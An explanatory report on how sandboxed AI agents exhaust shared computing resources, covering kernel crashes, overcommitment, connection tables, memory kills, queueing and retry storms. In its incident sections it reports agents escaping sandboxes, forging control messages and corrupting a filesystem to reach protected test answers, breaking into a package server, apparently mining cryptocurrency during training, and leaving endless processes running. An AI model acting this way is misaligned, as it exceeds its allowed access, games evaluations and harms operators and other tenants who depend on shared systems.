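# How Sandboxed AI Agents Harm Others Through Shared Computing Resources

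## What does a sandbox separate, and what do the agents inside it still share?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps by running commands and calling other programs. Companies usually run agents in sandboxes, execution environments that restrict what the program inside may read, change or contact. To save money, they pack many sandboxes onto one machine, so the agents share memory, disks and network links, and often online services. An agent can follow every rule of its sandbox and still slow or crash the work of other tenants, the users, agents or jobs that share the machine or service. Cloud engineers call this the noisy neighbour effect, and it predates AI agents. Direct measurements on agents date only from 2025 and 2026, so much of the explanation has to come from earlier research on shared computers.

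In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the memory use of coding agents working on open-source software projects, each in its own sandbox with no access to anyone else's files. They then replayed three of the recordings together, at fifty times the original speed, with 1,100 MB of memory for all three. The recordings peaked at 421, 406 and 406 MB. Any two would have fitted, but the three peaks totalled 1,233 MB, and the operating system killed one of the processes. Peaks like these come mostly from the commands that agents run, and a typical heavy command is a project's test suite. With one of the two models in the study, test runs at the 95th percentile added about 518 MB. The replay used memory traces and no live agents, so it demonstrates the collision but not how an agent would react to it.

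### How an agent and its sandbox work

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop starts with a list of messages that contains the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model reads the list and produces text. If the text contains a tool call, such as an instruction to run the tests, the program around the model parses it, starts a process inside the sandbox and adds the output to the list. The loop then repeats with the longer list until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a maximum number of steps.

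The model's text is a poor guide to how much memory a step will use, because a command of a few characters can take gigabytes. Zheng and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.11) between the number of conversation rounds and peak memory. In their most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, then fell back within seconds.

Any process on a Linux machine gets its memory, processor time, files and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox relies mainly on two kernel mechanisms, namespaces and control groups (cgroups). A namespace limits what a process can see. The Linux man-pages entry *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for process numbers, mounted file systems, network devices and user identities. Processes inside a namespace see what looks like a private copy of the resource it covers. A cgroup measures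 and limits what a group of processes uses. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes two memory limits that an administrator can set. Above the soft limit, the kernel slows the processes down and tries to reclaim memory. At the hard limit, it starts killing them. Both limits are off by default.

A container is a sandbox built from these mechanisms, and its processes run directly on the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the microVM software that Amazon Web Services wrote for its cloud functions, several years before coding agents. Each microVM adds about 3 MB of memory and boots in roughly an eighth of a second, which makes it practical to give every tenant a separate kernel. That kernel is mainly a security boundary. By design, the host's ordinary Linux scheduler and memory manager still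 handle contention between microVMs for processor time and memory.

### Permission and capacity

Namespaces and network rules determine whether a process may make a given request. The answer depends on the process and the request, so a sandbox can check each request as it arrives. But whether enough capacity will be left for everyone also depends on what all the other tenants hold at that moment, which a sandbox can't determine by inspecting a single request. In the replay, every memory request was legitimate, but together they exceeded the memory available.

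*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs sandboxes to train and test its agents. The paper includes a sample request for a container that sets both capacity limits and permissions. The capacity limits allow the container to use up to 4,096 MB of memory and four processor cores. The permissions allow it to contact PyPI, the public index of Python packages, but not npm, the equivalent for JavaScript. The capacity limits only cap what one tenant may use and don't guarantee that this much memory will be free. The request also doesn't specify how much the container may download from PyPI.

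Accounts of agent safety tend to focus on permissions. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes containment in terms of access boundaries: which folders the sandbox exposes, which internet domains it can reach, and where passwords are stored. These boundaries are necessary, but they don't determine whether one machine has enough resources to run two well-behaved agents.

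### What stays shared, layer by layer

Containers on one host share a kernel, including its finite tables, counters and locks. One such table is the connection table, where a host or gateway records every network connection passing through it. Cgroups count only some kernel structures. A kernel crash also affects every container using that kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a crash should affect only the containers in the same virtual machine.

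A microVM isolates memory less than one might expect, because its pages come from the same physical chips that other sandboxes on the host use. Huang and colleagues also point out that when a program inside a microVM frees memory, the host doesn't get it back unless the operator has set up explicit reporting. A two-second burst of memory use can therefore tie up host memory for much longer, and half of DeepSeek's microVMs last more than 15 minutes.

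Operators sometimes restore sharing that the sandbox had removed. Each microVM normally keeps its own page cache (copies of file data it has recently read), even when hundreds of microVMs read the same files. DeepSeek maps a single host copy into all the microVMs, which cut peak host memory by 40.2% in its tests. Agache and colleagues at Amazon, however, advise against sharing files between microVMs because one tenant could infer another's activity from timing. Knowing that two tenants run in separate microVMs is therefore not enough to know what they share.

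Any two tenants on the same chip share processor caches and memory bandwidth, even if they run separate kernels. Many processors also run two threads on each core, which compete for the core's circuits. DeepSeek found that this competition increased the latency of time-critical tasks by 45.2%. A scheduling policy that keeps unrelated background work off the neighbouring thread reduced the increase to 17.3%. Amazon turns off the paired threads on its microVM machines, though for security reasons.

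Disks have limited space and speed, and starting agents' sandboxes can strain them before the agents do any work. When DeepSeek started 8,192 containers across ten machines and downloaded each container's full set of files first, it wrote over 1,600 GB to disk per machine. Fetching files only when they were needed reduced this to about 700 GB. Sandboxes already running on those machines have to compete with these writes for disk space and speed.

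The remaining layers lie outside the machine. Sandboxes usually reach the internet through a common network gateway and fetch software from package mirrors, which are local copies of public indexes like PyPI. Huang and colleagues run several instances of these services because an outage makes agents fail tasks they could otherwise do. Agents also share the servers that run the language model, and each agent's loop stops while it waits for the next output. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports anecdotally that pass rates on coding tests vary with the time of day, probably because traffic changes the model's response time, but the company has not formally quantified this. Finally, agents share outside websites with visitors who are not the operator's tenants.

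| Layer | Container | MicroVM | Separate machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tables, counters, locks | shared | mostly separate | separate |
| Memory | shared | shared | separate |
| Processor caches, memory bandwidth | shared | shared | separate |
| Local disk | shared | shared | separate |
| Network gateway | shared | shared | shared |
| Package mirrors | shared | shared | shared |
| Model-serving capacity | shared | shared | shared |
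| Outside websites | shared | shared | shared |

The entry is "mostly separate" because the host kernel still handles a microVM's disk and network traffic. The last column assumes one operator with a common gateway and common mirrors. Spending more money can change some of those entries. A company that serves its own model can reserve hardware for one group of agents, though an outside customer can't easily do that. The public web stays shared however much anyone spends.

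### Why operators promise more than they have

Operators usually overcommit their machines, promising tenants more of a resource in total than the machine has, because few tenants use their full share at once. Linux permits this, and Heo notes that the limits of sibling cgroups may add up to more than their parent has available. Sharing would do little harm without overcommitment, because each machine would hold only as many tenants as it could serve at their peaks.

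Agents seem well suited to sharing a machine, because a sandbox sits idle while the model generates text. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested, and single machines have run stably with 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. If each of those 3,200 containers had a memory cap of 4,096 MB, as in the sample request, the caps would total about 13 TB, while DeepSeek's machines average around 1.6 TB of memory.

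Agache and colleagues call the practice "a statistical bet". Suppose N tenants have independent demands, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Total demand has mean Nμ and standard deviation σ√N. To meet it 99.99% of the time, the operator needs a capacity of roughly Nμ + 3.7σ√N. The spare capacity, as a fraction of average use, is 3.7σ/(μ√N), which shrinks as tenants are added. If σ equals μ, the operator needs about 37% spare capacity for a hundred tenants and about 12% for a thousand. Amazon has run its cloud functions in production while promising up to ten times the resources its hardware had, and reported no issues.

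This calculation assumes that tenants' demands are independent. If all demands rise together, the standard deviation of the total is Nσ, and the operator needs 370% spare capacity regardless of the number of tenants. Agache and colleagues warn that jobs from the same application behave like a single job for this purpose. A DeepSeek training run can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once, and all of them begin by setting themselves up, so the assumption seems to fit agents poorly at those moments. Waiting agents also free only some of their resources, because their processor time returns to the pool but much of their memory stays occupied. Zheng and colleagues found that memory, not processor time, determines how many agents fit on a machine.

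Strict limits can make tasks fail, which is part of the appeal of overcommitting. Anthropic ran the same coding benchmark under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail when each container had a guaranteed amount and was killed for exceeding it, compared with 0.5% when there was no cap. Leaving room for short bursts protects the agent that has them, but whether it hurts the neighbours depends on how many agents need the extra resources at once.

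### Why exhaustion counts as a side effect

AI safety researchers called this kind of harm a "side effect" before language-model agents existed. A side effect, in this sense, is a change that an agent causes but that its task did not require and its instructions did not mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose job is to move a box across a room. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way, because an objective about one part of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest. The designer meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but no one can list all the constraints.

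Using up a shared resource fits the definition of a side effect. The instruction to fix a bug and run the tests doesn't mention other tenants' memory, and the bug can be fixed without killing their processes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also treats side effects as a stand-in for its main concern, negative externalities, which are harms to others. Crashing another tenant's process is a clearer example of such a harm than the paper's own example of a robot breaking a vase.

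The comparison is loose in one respect, because a single robot breaks the vase, whereas no single agent's use was excessive in the replay, and removing any one of the three would have saved the others. That makes it hard to say which agent's side effect the killed process was. This matters for impact measures, which are formulas that score how much an agent changes the world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that most early proposals compared the result with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and by that test each of the three agents caused the whole loss.

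Agents can harm others through shared resources without escaping their sandboxes. DeepSeek has seen agents fill storage and crash kernels with ordinary commands that they were allowed to run. Breakouts and data theft are different because they are failures of permission, and they have their own literature and remedies. Anthropic has described Claude models escaping a sandbox to complete a task, and an attack in which Claude sent a user's files to a stranger's account through an approved internet domain. DeepSeek has also seen a failure of permission, in which its agents forged messages to the platform's control software in search of test answers.

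## What damage have sandboxed agents done to shared systems?

DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have published first-hand accounts of agents damaging systems that other jobs depended on. These accounts show that such damage occurs, but the companies don't report how often it happens or how many other jobs failed. The remaining evidence is weaker: an academic experiment in which people tried to make agents misbehave, a third-hand story about an accounting agent, and warnings from university computing centres.

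### Kernels and disks

One unit of DeepSeek's sandbox platform, with about 160 machines, starts roughly three million sandboxes on a typical day, so even rare commands are likely to turn up. Huang and colleagues, who built the platform, describe three failures that agents caused unintentionally, by running an ordinary command or making a mistake.

In one case, an agent ran a text search over every file on the system, starting from the root directory. On Linux, such a search reaches /proc, which looks like a folder of files but stores nothing. When a program reads an entry in /proc, the kernel runs some code and returns the result as the file's contents. Reading one of these entries triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Coding agents search files constantly, and this search was unusual only because it started at the root directory. The system didn't run out of any resource, so a cap on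 memory or processor time would probably not have prevented the crash.

Another agent was doing a security exercise that required it to attack a separate virtual machine. Its attack commands instead ran inside its own container and crashed the kernel there.

DeepSeek groups its containers inside virtual machines, so a kernel crash stops every container in the same group. The virtual machine in its container tests had 192 processor threads and 512 GB of memory, and one of those tests spread 8,192 containers over ten machines. If each machine held one such virtual machine, a single crash could have stopped about 800 containers. This is only an estimate from a test set-up, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many neighbours, if any, the real crashes affected. They mention keeping different users' sandboxes apart as a partial remedy. A crash then reaches fewer people, but fewer sandboxes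 fit on each machine.

The third failure involved "yes", a small program that prints the same line until something stops it. People use it to answer other programs' confirmation questions. DeepSeek's platform records the output of every command so that whoever started the job can collect it later. An agent ran "yes", nothing stopped it, and the platform's recording software wrote tens of gigabytes to a file, though the agent itself never wrote to one. The machines in DeepSeek's container tests had 5.8 TB of local storage, so one such recording would be a nuisance, but a little over a hundred at 50 GB each would fill a machine. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers on a single machine.

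In a separate case, an agent that was trying to reach protected test answers corrupted a filesystem and forced it to shut down.

DeepSeek restricts which files and internal communication channels an agent's processes may use, and which internet services each sandbox may contact, mainly to stop agents from finding answers they shouldn't have. The agent that corrupted the filesystem was trying to get around the existing restrictions on files and channels. Huang and colleagues write that these controls "do not provide a general defense against destructive behavior", and give kernel bugs as their example. The search from the root directory suggests why, since an administrator can forbid a dangerous file only after learning that it is dangerous, and this one looked like any other file until the crash.

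These are the most relevant cases on record because they come from a production system where thousands of sandboxes share each machine. The system's operators reported them and had little reason to invent failures of their own platform. But they described each case in only a few sentences, without giving a date or naming the model involved.

### Training hardware and a package server

Alibaba's case concerns graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI models. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes Alibaba's training of an agent model called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

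The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times, over several training runs. The engineers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the commands that led to the traffic. The prompts contained no request for mining, and the tasks didn't require it.

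The mining took GPU capacity away from training and raised the company's costs, so the known victim was Alibaba itself. *Let It Flow* gives no figure for the lost capacity or the money. The matching times are good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic and that no outsider was directing it. They are weaker evidence of why the agent ran those commands, because an agent that set out to mine would leave the same pattern as one that ran a downloaded program containing a hidden miner. Alibaba's team interprets its logs as showing that the agent took the initiative.

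OpenAI's sandboxed agents installed software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted and many sandboxes shared. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), sustained activity by agents made the server unavailable on July 4, 2026. OpenAI took it offline the next day and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

Heavy use caused only part of that downtime. Agents had also broken into the server, and OpenAI had to remove their access before it could safely carry on. The initial outage came from overload and could affect any sandbox that needed to install a package, including those whose agents had done nothing wrong. OpenAI says that its customers' products stayed available, but it doesn't say how many requests the agents made or which internal jobs failed.

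### Tokens, background scripts and a mail server

The most detailed record comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that encouraged twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage. It could run any shell command, send and receive email, and message people and other agents on Discord. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings. The other participants had no authority over it but could message it, and it often did what they asked.

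One of the experiments grew out of a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then tried to create a real loop, in four attempts:

1. A participant asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. The agent checked for about three minutes, at growing intervals, and then stopped.
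2. The participant asked the same agent to write the time of its last check into the file that it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. The agent started two background scripts with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the participant asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop. It left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.
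3. The participant asked the agent to compare notes with a second agent. The second agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code for comparison. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
4. The participant told both agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. They went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Along the way they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and one of them scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely.

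The nine-day exchange was less serious than its length suggests. It used only 60,000 tokens, about 280 an hour, and the agents were following instructions to reply to every message, with no rule for when to stop. The background scripts are better evidence of a problem because, although the request was a trap, nobody told the agent to respond with processes that would never end. Such processes keep running after the conversation is over and would pile up on a crowded host. In this experiment every agent had its own machine, so the scripts took no resources from other agents.

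In another test, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and they created a file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB, until the agent's owner confirmed that the email server had stopped working. Shapira and colleagues don't identify the limit that the emails hit, but it was probably in the mail service, because the attachments totaled roughly 100 MB, or half a percent of the storage on the agent's machine. Although the researcher sent the data, the agent contributed by letting the messages accumulate without warning its owner. An unattended mailbox with no AI behind it might have failed in the same way.

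People provoked all of these failures, as the researchers intended. Shapira and colleagues correctly argue that a single concrete example is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, but it can't show how often agents would do the same in normal use. Two of the four attempts to create a loop did not produce one.

A loop can cost far more when each step calls an expensive service. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial company that found a corrupted value in a ledger. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to repair the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, costing about $50,000, and disrupted live business transactions. The agent had direct access to the company's billing databases, which may be how the loop affected other users.

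If the details are right, this case would be more telling than the nine-day exchange because no attacker was involved. But the evidence is third-hand, since Churchill, writing on a vendor's blog, relies on a news article about a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. He doesn't name the company or say whether the agent ran in a sandbox.

### Login nodes at universities

Universities have shared computers among strangers for decades, and their support staff now see agents running on them. A research cluster has a few login nodes, where everyone edits files and prepares work. Users are supposed to submit heavy jobs to a scheduler, the program that assigns them to the cluster's other machines. A coding agent on a login node usually runs under its user's ordinary account, often without its own sandbox, so the evidence from clusters bears only indirectly on sandboxed agents. In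 both cases, though, one user's commands slow down a machine that everybody needs.

Christina Koch leads the staff who help researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC). CHTC's *Research Computing Facilitation* (2026) summarises a June 2026 talk in which she looked back on 13 years of this work. She said researchers overloaded login nodes long before AI agents existed, but AI has made such problems faster and larger. In *YOL-No*, her colleague Ross (2026) writes that the staff fear agents might compile software on the login node, get stuck installing packages over and over, or submit 10,000 separate jobs because a user said "run at scale". Ross doesn't count actual incidents.

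Other centres have already changed their rules. *hpc good conduct*, Case Western Reserve University's guide for cluster users, states that AI agents are "no longer appropriate to use on login nodes" because they often consume computing resources there. The word "often" suggests staff have seen this happen. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans autonomous AI workflows on its shared research computers and allows staff to end agent processes that slow the system or harm other users. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* warns of runaway loops and excessive processor and memory use.

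The University of Southern California still allows agents on its clusters, but USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* warns that one wrong command could slow a login node for hundreds of people. The university's computing centre therefore wrote software that inspects each command an agent proposes and blocks heavy computation on login nodes. Before relying on it, staff tested agents in more than sixty realistic scenarios on the cluster. This effort suggests the problem is real, but rules and precautions are much weaker evidence than a dated outage with a known cause.

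An outage of that kind happened at Harvard, apparently without an agent. Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Cannon cluster down* records that the scheduler crashed at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon because one user ran a large query against its database. The status page lists the outage at 66 hours and 24 minutes and doesn't mention AI. A user therefore needs no special ability to bring down a shared cluster with a single request. If Koch is right, agents mainly change how quickly and how often one person's account can produce such requests.

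### Mistakes, side effects and provoked failures

Safety researchers use "side effect" broadly enough to cover nearly all of this damage, because no task required it. The cases can be divided further by cause. In an ordinary mistake, the agent could have done its task just as well without the harmful command. A side effect in the narrower sense comes from something the agent was doing to reach its goal, so stopping might have slowed its progress. In a provoked failure, a person set out to make the agent misbehave.

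| Cause | Case | What failed or was lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | Search from the root directory | Kernel | Huang and colleagues |
| Ordinary mistake | Attack commands run in the wrong place | Kernel | Huang and colleagues |
| Ordinary mistake | Endless output | Storage space | Huang and colleagues |
| Side effect of pursuing the task | Search for protected answers | Filesystem | Huang and colleagues |
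| Side effect of pursuing the task | Heavy use of the package server | Software installation | OpenAI |
| Side effect of pursuing the task | Repeated repair of a ledger entry | Money, live transactions | Churchill |
| Uncertain | Cryptocurrency mining | GPU capacity | *Let It Flow* |
| Provoked failure | Background scripts with no end | A little processor time | Shapira and colleagues |
| Provoked failure | Nine-day conversation | About 60,000 tokens | Shapira and colleagues |
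| Provoked failure | Large email attachments | Mail server | Shapira and colleagues |

The mining case is hard to classify. Alibaba's team calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect, meaning a means to some further end, but doesn't identify what the agent gained from it. It is unclear how mining would help an agent complete a programming task. If a downloaded program did the mining, the case would be an ordinary mistake. The background scripts are also hard to classify, because a person set the trap but the agent chose to leave processes running forever.

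More capable agents should make fewer ordinary mistakes per command, because a more careful agent would search only the project folder, which would not hinder its task. Harm that comes from pursuing the task may not decline in the same way, since persistence can make it worse. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on their evaluation tasks, even when the tasks appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort on reasoning.

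## How does one agent's resource use make other users fail?

Most published incident reports describe an agent's command and the damaged system but omit the steps between them. Those steps are familiar from ordinary shared computers. A finite table can fill, memory can run out, a queue can grow too long, and clients that keep retrying can keep a service down after the original cause has gone. The evidence comes from Linux's code and documentation, queueing theory, laboratory tests and records of cloud outages. Almost none of it involves AI agents, but an agent's commands use the same kernels and servers as anyone else's.

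### A connection table fills

Sandboxes that reach the internet through one gateway usually share its public address. The gateway keeps a connection table to work out which sandbox each reply belongs to. According to the network company Cloudflare, each entry in the Linux version of this table holds the protocol, the address and port number at both ends, and the current state of the connection.

Entries remain after the connections they describe have ended. The Linux kernel documentation's *Netfilter Conntrack Sysfs variables* lists how long they last by default. Web pages and package downloads mostly use TCP connections, whose entries normally stay for 120 seconds after the connection closes. If an open TCP connection carries no traffic, its entry stays for five days. The entry for a short exchange over UDP, a simpler protocol often used to look up a website's address, stays for 30 seconds.

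Westphal explains in *improvements to conntrack table overflow handling* that when the table is full, the kernel searches eight nearby slots for a connection that hasn't yet had two-way traffic and deletes it to make room. If it finds none, it drops the packet that would have opened the new connection, while connections already in the table continue as before. Cloudflare tested this by shrinking a table to seven entries and sending ten opening packets. Seven got through, and the kernel dropped the other three although no firewall rule rejected them.

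When this happens, a program on the far side of a gateway gets no reply, so it waits and tries again. A program that sends UDP packets from the machine with the full table gets the error "Operation not permitted". Linux also uses this message for forbidden actions, so an agent or a person could easily spend time looking for a permission problem that doesn't exist.

Suppose a gateway's table holds 262,144 entries, each agent opens 500 short connections a second, and each entry lasts 120 seconds. The number of entries that one agent holds is the rate multiplied by the lifetime:

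500 × 120 = 60,000

Four agents hold 240,000 entries in the table without anyone noticing a problem. When a fifth agent starts, the table gains 500 entries a second and fills in about 44 seconds. The five agents now need 300,000 entries, which is 37,856 more than the table can hold, so on average about 12.6% of new connections fail. The kernel drops new connections regardless of who filled the table, so the failures affect everyone behind the gateway. If the failures are random, a neighbour whose package installation needs 20 connections has only about a 7% chance of making all of them at the first attempt. The neighbour's software will probably resend the lost packets, which adds more attempts and raises the share that fail.

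Five hundred connections a second is a lot for one agent, though a web crawler or a load test could reach it. Many agents that each open only a few connections can together reach the same rate. If entries last 120 seconds, this table fills at about 2,180 new connections a second. That is about 0.7 a second per container across 3,200 containers, the number DeepSeek has run on a single machine.

Current Linux should do better than the example suggests. Westphal's 2017 patch to *netfilter*, the kernel's firewall code, lets the kernel delete entries for closing connections early while the table is more than 95% full, and nearly all the entries in the example are for closing connections. But the kernel starts this clean-up only after a new connection has already failed, and it scans the table at intervals, so a fast burst could fill the table faster than the kernel clears it. The clean-up also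 doesn't remove entries for open connections, so an agent that opened one connection a second and never closed any would still fill the table in about three days.

The table's largest default size is 262,144 entries. The kernel allows one entry for every 16,384 bytes of memory, up to that maximum, which a machine with 4 GB already reaches. One of DeepSeek's servers, with about 1.6 TB, would by default get the same size table as a 4 GB laptop. An entry takes at least 256 bytes, so a full table needs only about 67 MB, and neighbours can lose connections while almost all of the machine's memory is free. An administrator who knows about the limit can raise it with one command.

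Whether one container can use up another's connection-tracking entries depends on whether the kernel counts them together. All the network namespaces on a host store their entries in one table, as Westphal noted in *netfilter* when making that change. But the kernel counts each namespace's entries separately and compares each count with the same host-wide maximum, as the code in a later patch by Westphal confirms. A container that reaches the maximum in its own namespace therefore shouldn't block connections that the kernel counts only in another. Haley (2016) reported on the *netfilter* mailing list that he had seen attacks fill the table for certain users while others were unaffected.

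This separation disappears once traffic from several sandboxes passes through the namespace of the host or gateway, because the kernel counts it all together there. In an October 2025 post to the *netfilter* mailing list, Westphal reported testing a change that would give each namespace its own maximum, capped by the host's. With this change, an operator could make a container's excess connections fail inside the container, before they reach the shared count.

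Tables of this size do fill up on ordinary cloud systems. Red Hat's support article *Overcloud compute nodes reject connection* shows a cloud server with all 262,144 table entries in use and a log full of dropped-packet messages. Platform9's *Degraded Instance Connectivity*, also a support article, describes virtual machines whose combined connections exceed their host's limit, which makes their connections slow down or time out. The Platform9 case shows that giving each tenant a separate kernel, as a microVM does, doesn't prevent this problem when the host tracks everyone's connections.

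### Memory runs out

The kernel has several ways to postpone a memory shortage. When free memory gets low, it first reclaims memory whose contents it can replace, mostly copies of files that programs have read recently. This doesn't slow a program down until it needs one of those files again and has to wait for the disk. If the operator has set aside disk space for swapping, the kernel can also move some of the programs' own data to disk. Reading data back from even a fast disk takes hundreds of times longer than reading it from memory. At this stage, a neighbour can become very slow even though its own behaviour hasn't changed.

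If none of this frees enough memory, the kernel scores every process, mainly by how much memory it holds, and kills the one with the highest score. The score doesn't depend on which process's memory use has just grown or which process made the request that the machine couldn't meet.

A machine with 64 GB of memory might run six coding agents alongside one tenant's database, which has used a steady 40 GB for weeks. Each agent works on a task like the most extreme one that Zheng and colleagues recorded, which used 264 MB on average and 4,060 MB at its peak. Together the agents usually need about 1.6 GB, so about a third of the machine's memory is free. If all six peak at once, they need 24.4 GB, and the total of 64.4 GB exceeds the machine's memory. By default the kernel then kills the database because it is the largest process, which frees more than enough memory for the agents' tests to finish.

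A cap of 5 GB on each agent wouldn't have saved the database, because none of the agents exceeded it. Caps change the outcome only when a sandbox reaches its own limit, because the kernel then looks only inside that sandbox for a process to kill. The operator could lower the database's score, but the kernel would then kill another process. The killed process can't save its work or write an error message, so its owner may see only that it has disappeared.

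### Queues lengthen

A package mirror or a disk can make its users suffer without running out of anything. It handles a limited number of requests at a time, and the others wait. Queueing theory describes how long. Let μ be the service rate, the number of requests a server can complete per second, and λ the arrival rate. In the simplest model there is one server, requests arrive independently at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average (with an exponential distribution). The mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is then

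T = 1/(μ − λ)

This holds only while λ is smaller than μ. If requests arrive faster than the server can complete them, the queue grows without limit. In the same model, the share of requests that take longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ−λ)t). The table assumes a server that can complete ten requests a second and clients that give up after three seconds.

| Load | Mean time | Share taking over 3 seconds |
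|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 s | 0.00003% |
| 80% | 0.5 s | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1 s | 5% |
| 95% | 2 s | 22% |
| 99% | 10 s | 74% |

Raising the load from 50% to 90% makes the average request take five times as long, although the server still has a tenth of its capacity unused. The average wait before the server starts on a request grows ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. As the last column shows, almost no requests reach the three-second limit at half load, but one in twenty does at 90%. The client treats those requests as failed even if the server completes them a moment later.

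The harm an agent does therefore depends on how much of the server's capacity the other tenants are already using. Suppose the agent sends 0.9 requests a second. If the other tenants use half of the capacity, the agent raises the mean response time from 0.2 to 0.24 seconds, which nobody would notice. If they use 90%, the same requests raise it from one second to ten. The agent's request rate is the same in both cases, so it can't use that rate to tell which one it is in.

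Real services don't follow the formula exactly. A service with many parallel servers can run closer to full before delays become serious. Bursts of requests make delays serious at lower load, and agents can produce large bursts, such as when a training run starts thousands of sandboxes at once. In both cases, delays still rise slowly at first and then very steeply near full load.

Competition for processor caches and memory bandwidth causes a similar slowdown at a much smaller scale. A cache is a small, fast store on the chip that holds data the processor has used recently. Programs on different cores often share the largest cache, so when an agent compiles a big project, its data pushes out other programs' data. Those programs then have to fetch their data from main memory, which takes several times as long, and their fetches queue behind the compiler's on the shared memory channels. They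 still produce correct results without errors, but they take longer to finish.

The 45.2% slowdown that DeepSeek measured between threads on one core is only a rough guide to the size of such effects, because those threads compete for computing circuits as well as caches. Two programs on separate cores would compete only for the outer cache and memory bandwidth, and the slowdown would depend heavily on how much data each program uses.

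### A failure outlasts its cause

If an agent lengthens a queue, the delay usually goes away soon after the agent stops, but sometimes it persists. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, describes in general terms how services stay down after the original problem has gone. In a metastable failure, a trigger such as a burst of requests or a temporary loss of capacity overloads the service. The overload then starts a feedback loop that keeps the service overloaded without the trigger. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

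The most common feedback loop is a retry storm. Suppose an agent's test run takes processor time away from a server on the same machine. The server slows down, its queue grows, and requests start to wait longer than their clients' timeout, so the clients send them again. The server usually can't detect that the first copy has timed out, so it processes both, and much of the work it completes is useless. More requests time out, and more clients retry. When the test run ends, the server returns to full speed, but by then the original requests and the retries together exceed what it can handle even at that speed.

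*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) reproduced this with a real database. Three servers held copies of the data, and clients successfully wrote about 6,200 records a second. A client that got no answer within three seconds tried again, up to four times. The researchers cut the main server's processor time for a few seconds and checked whether the database recovered.

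| Cut in processor time | Duration | Requests per second before the cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 9 s | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 6,200 | did not recover |
| 80% | 10 s | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients were soon making about 20,000 attempts a second, and only about 600 succeeded. This continued long after the server had its processor time back, until the test ended at 500 seconds. One more second of lost processor time, or two more percentage points, was enough to turn a brief dip into this lasting outage. The exact thresholds apply only to this small test system. But on a crowded machine, a neighbour will often take most of a processor for ten seconds, and a coding agent's test suite could easily do this.

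Huang, Magnusson and colleagues also derived a load below which a service is safe from this kind of failure. Let C be the service's normal capacity. Let w_L be the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the load, and w_C the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. The service always recovers once the trigger has gone if its normal load stays below

C / (w_L × w_C)

With at most four retries, each request can turn into five, so w_L is 5. If capacity isn't affected, the service is safe below 20% load. For the server in the queueing example, that means staying under two requests a second. At 50% load, its delays are barely noticeable, but it is already vulnerable. If clients retry without limit, no load is safe. The bound assumes the worst case, so a service above it may well survive most triggers, and the database survived three of the four.

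Few operators would accept machines that are 80% idle, so most services run in the vulnerable range on purpose. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times its capacity. Requests time out before their answers get back to the cache, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues. Operators of agent sandboxes make a similar choice when they overcommit their machines.

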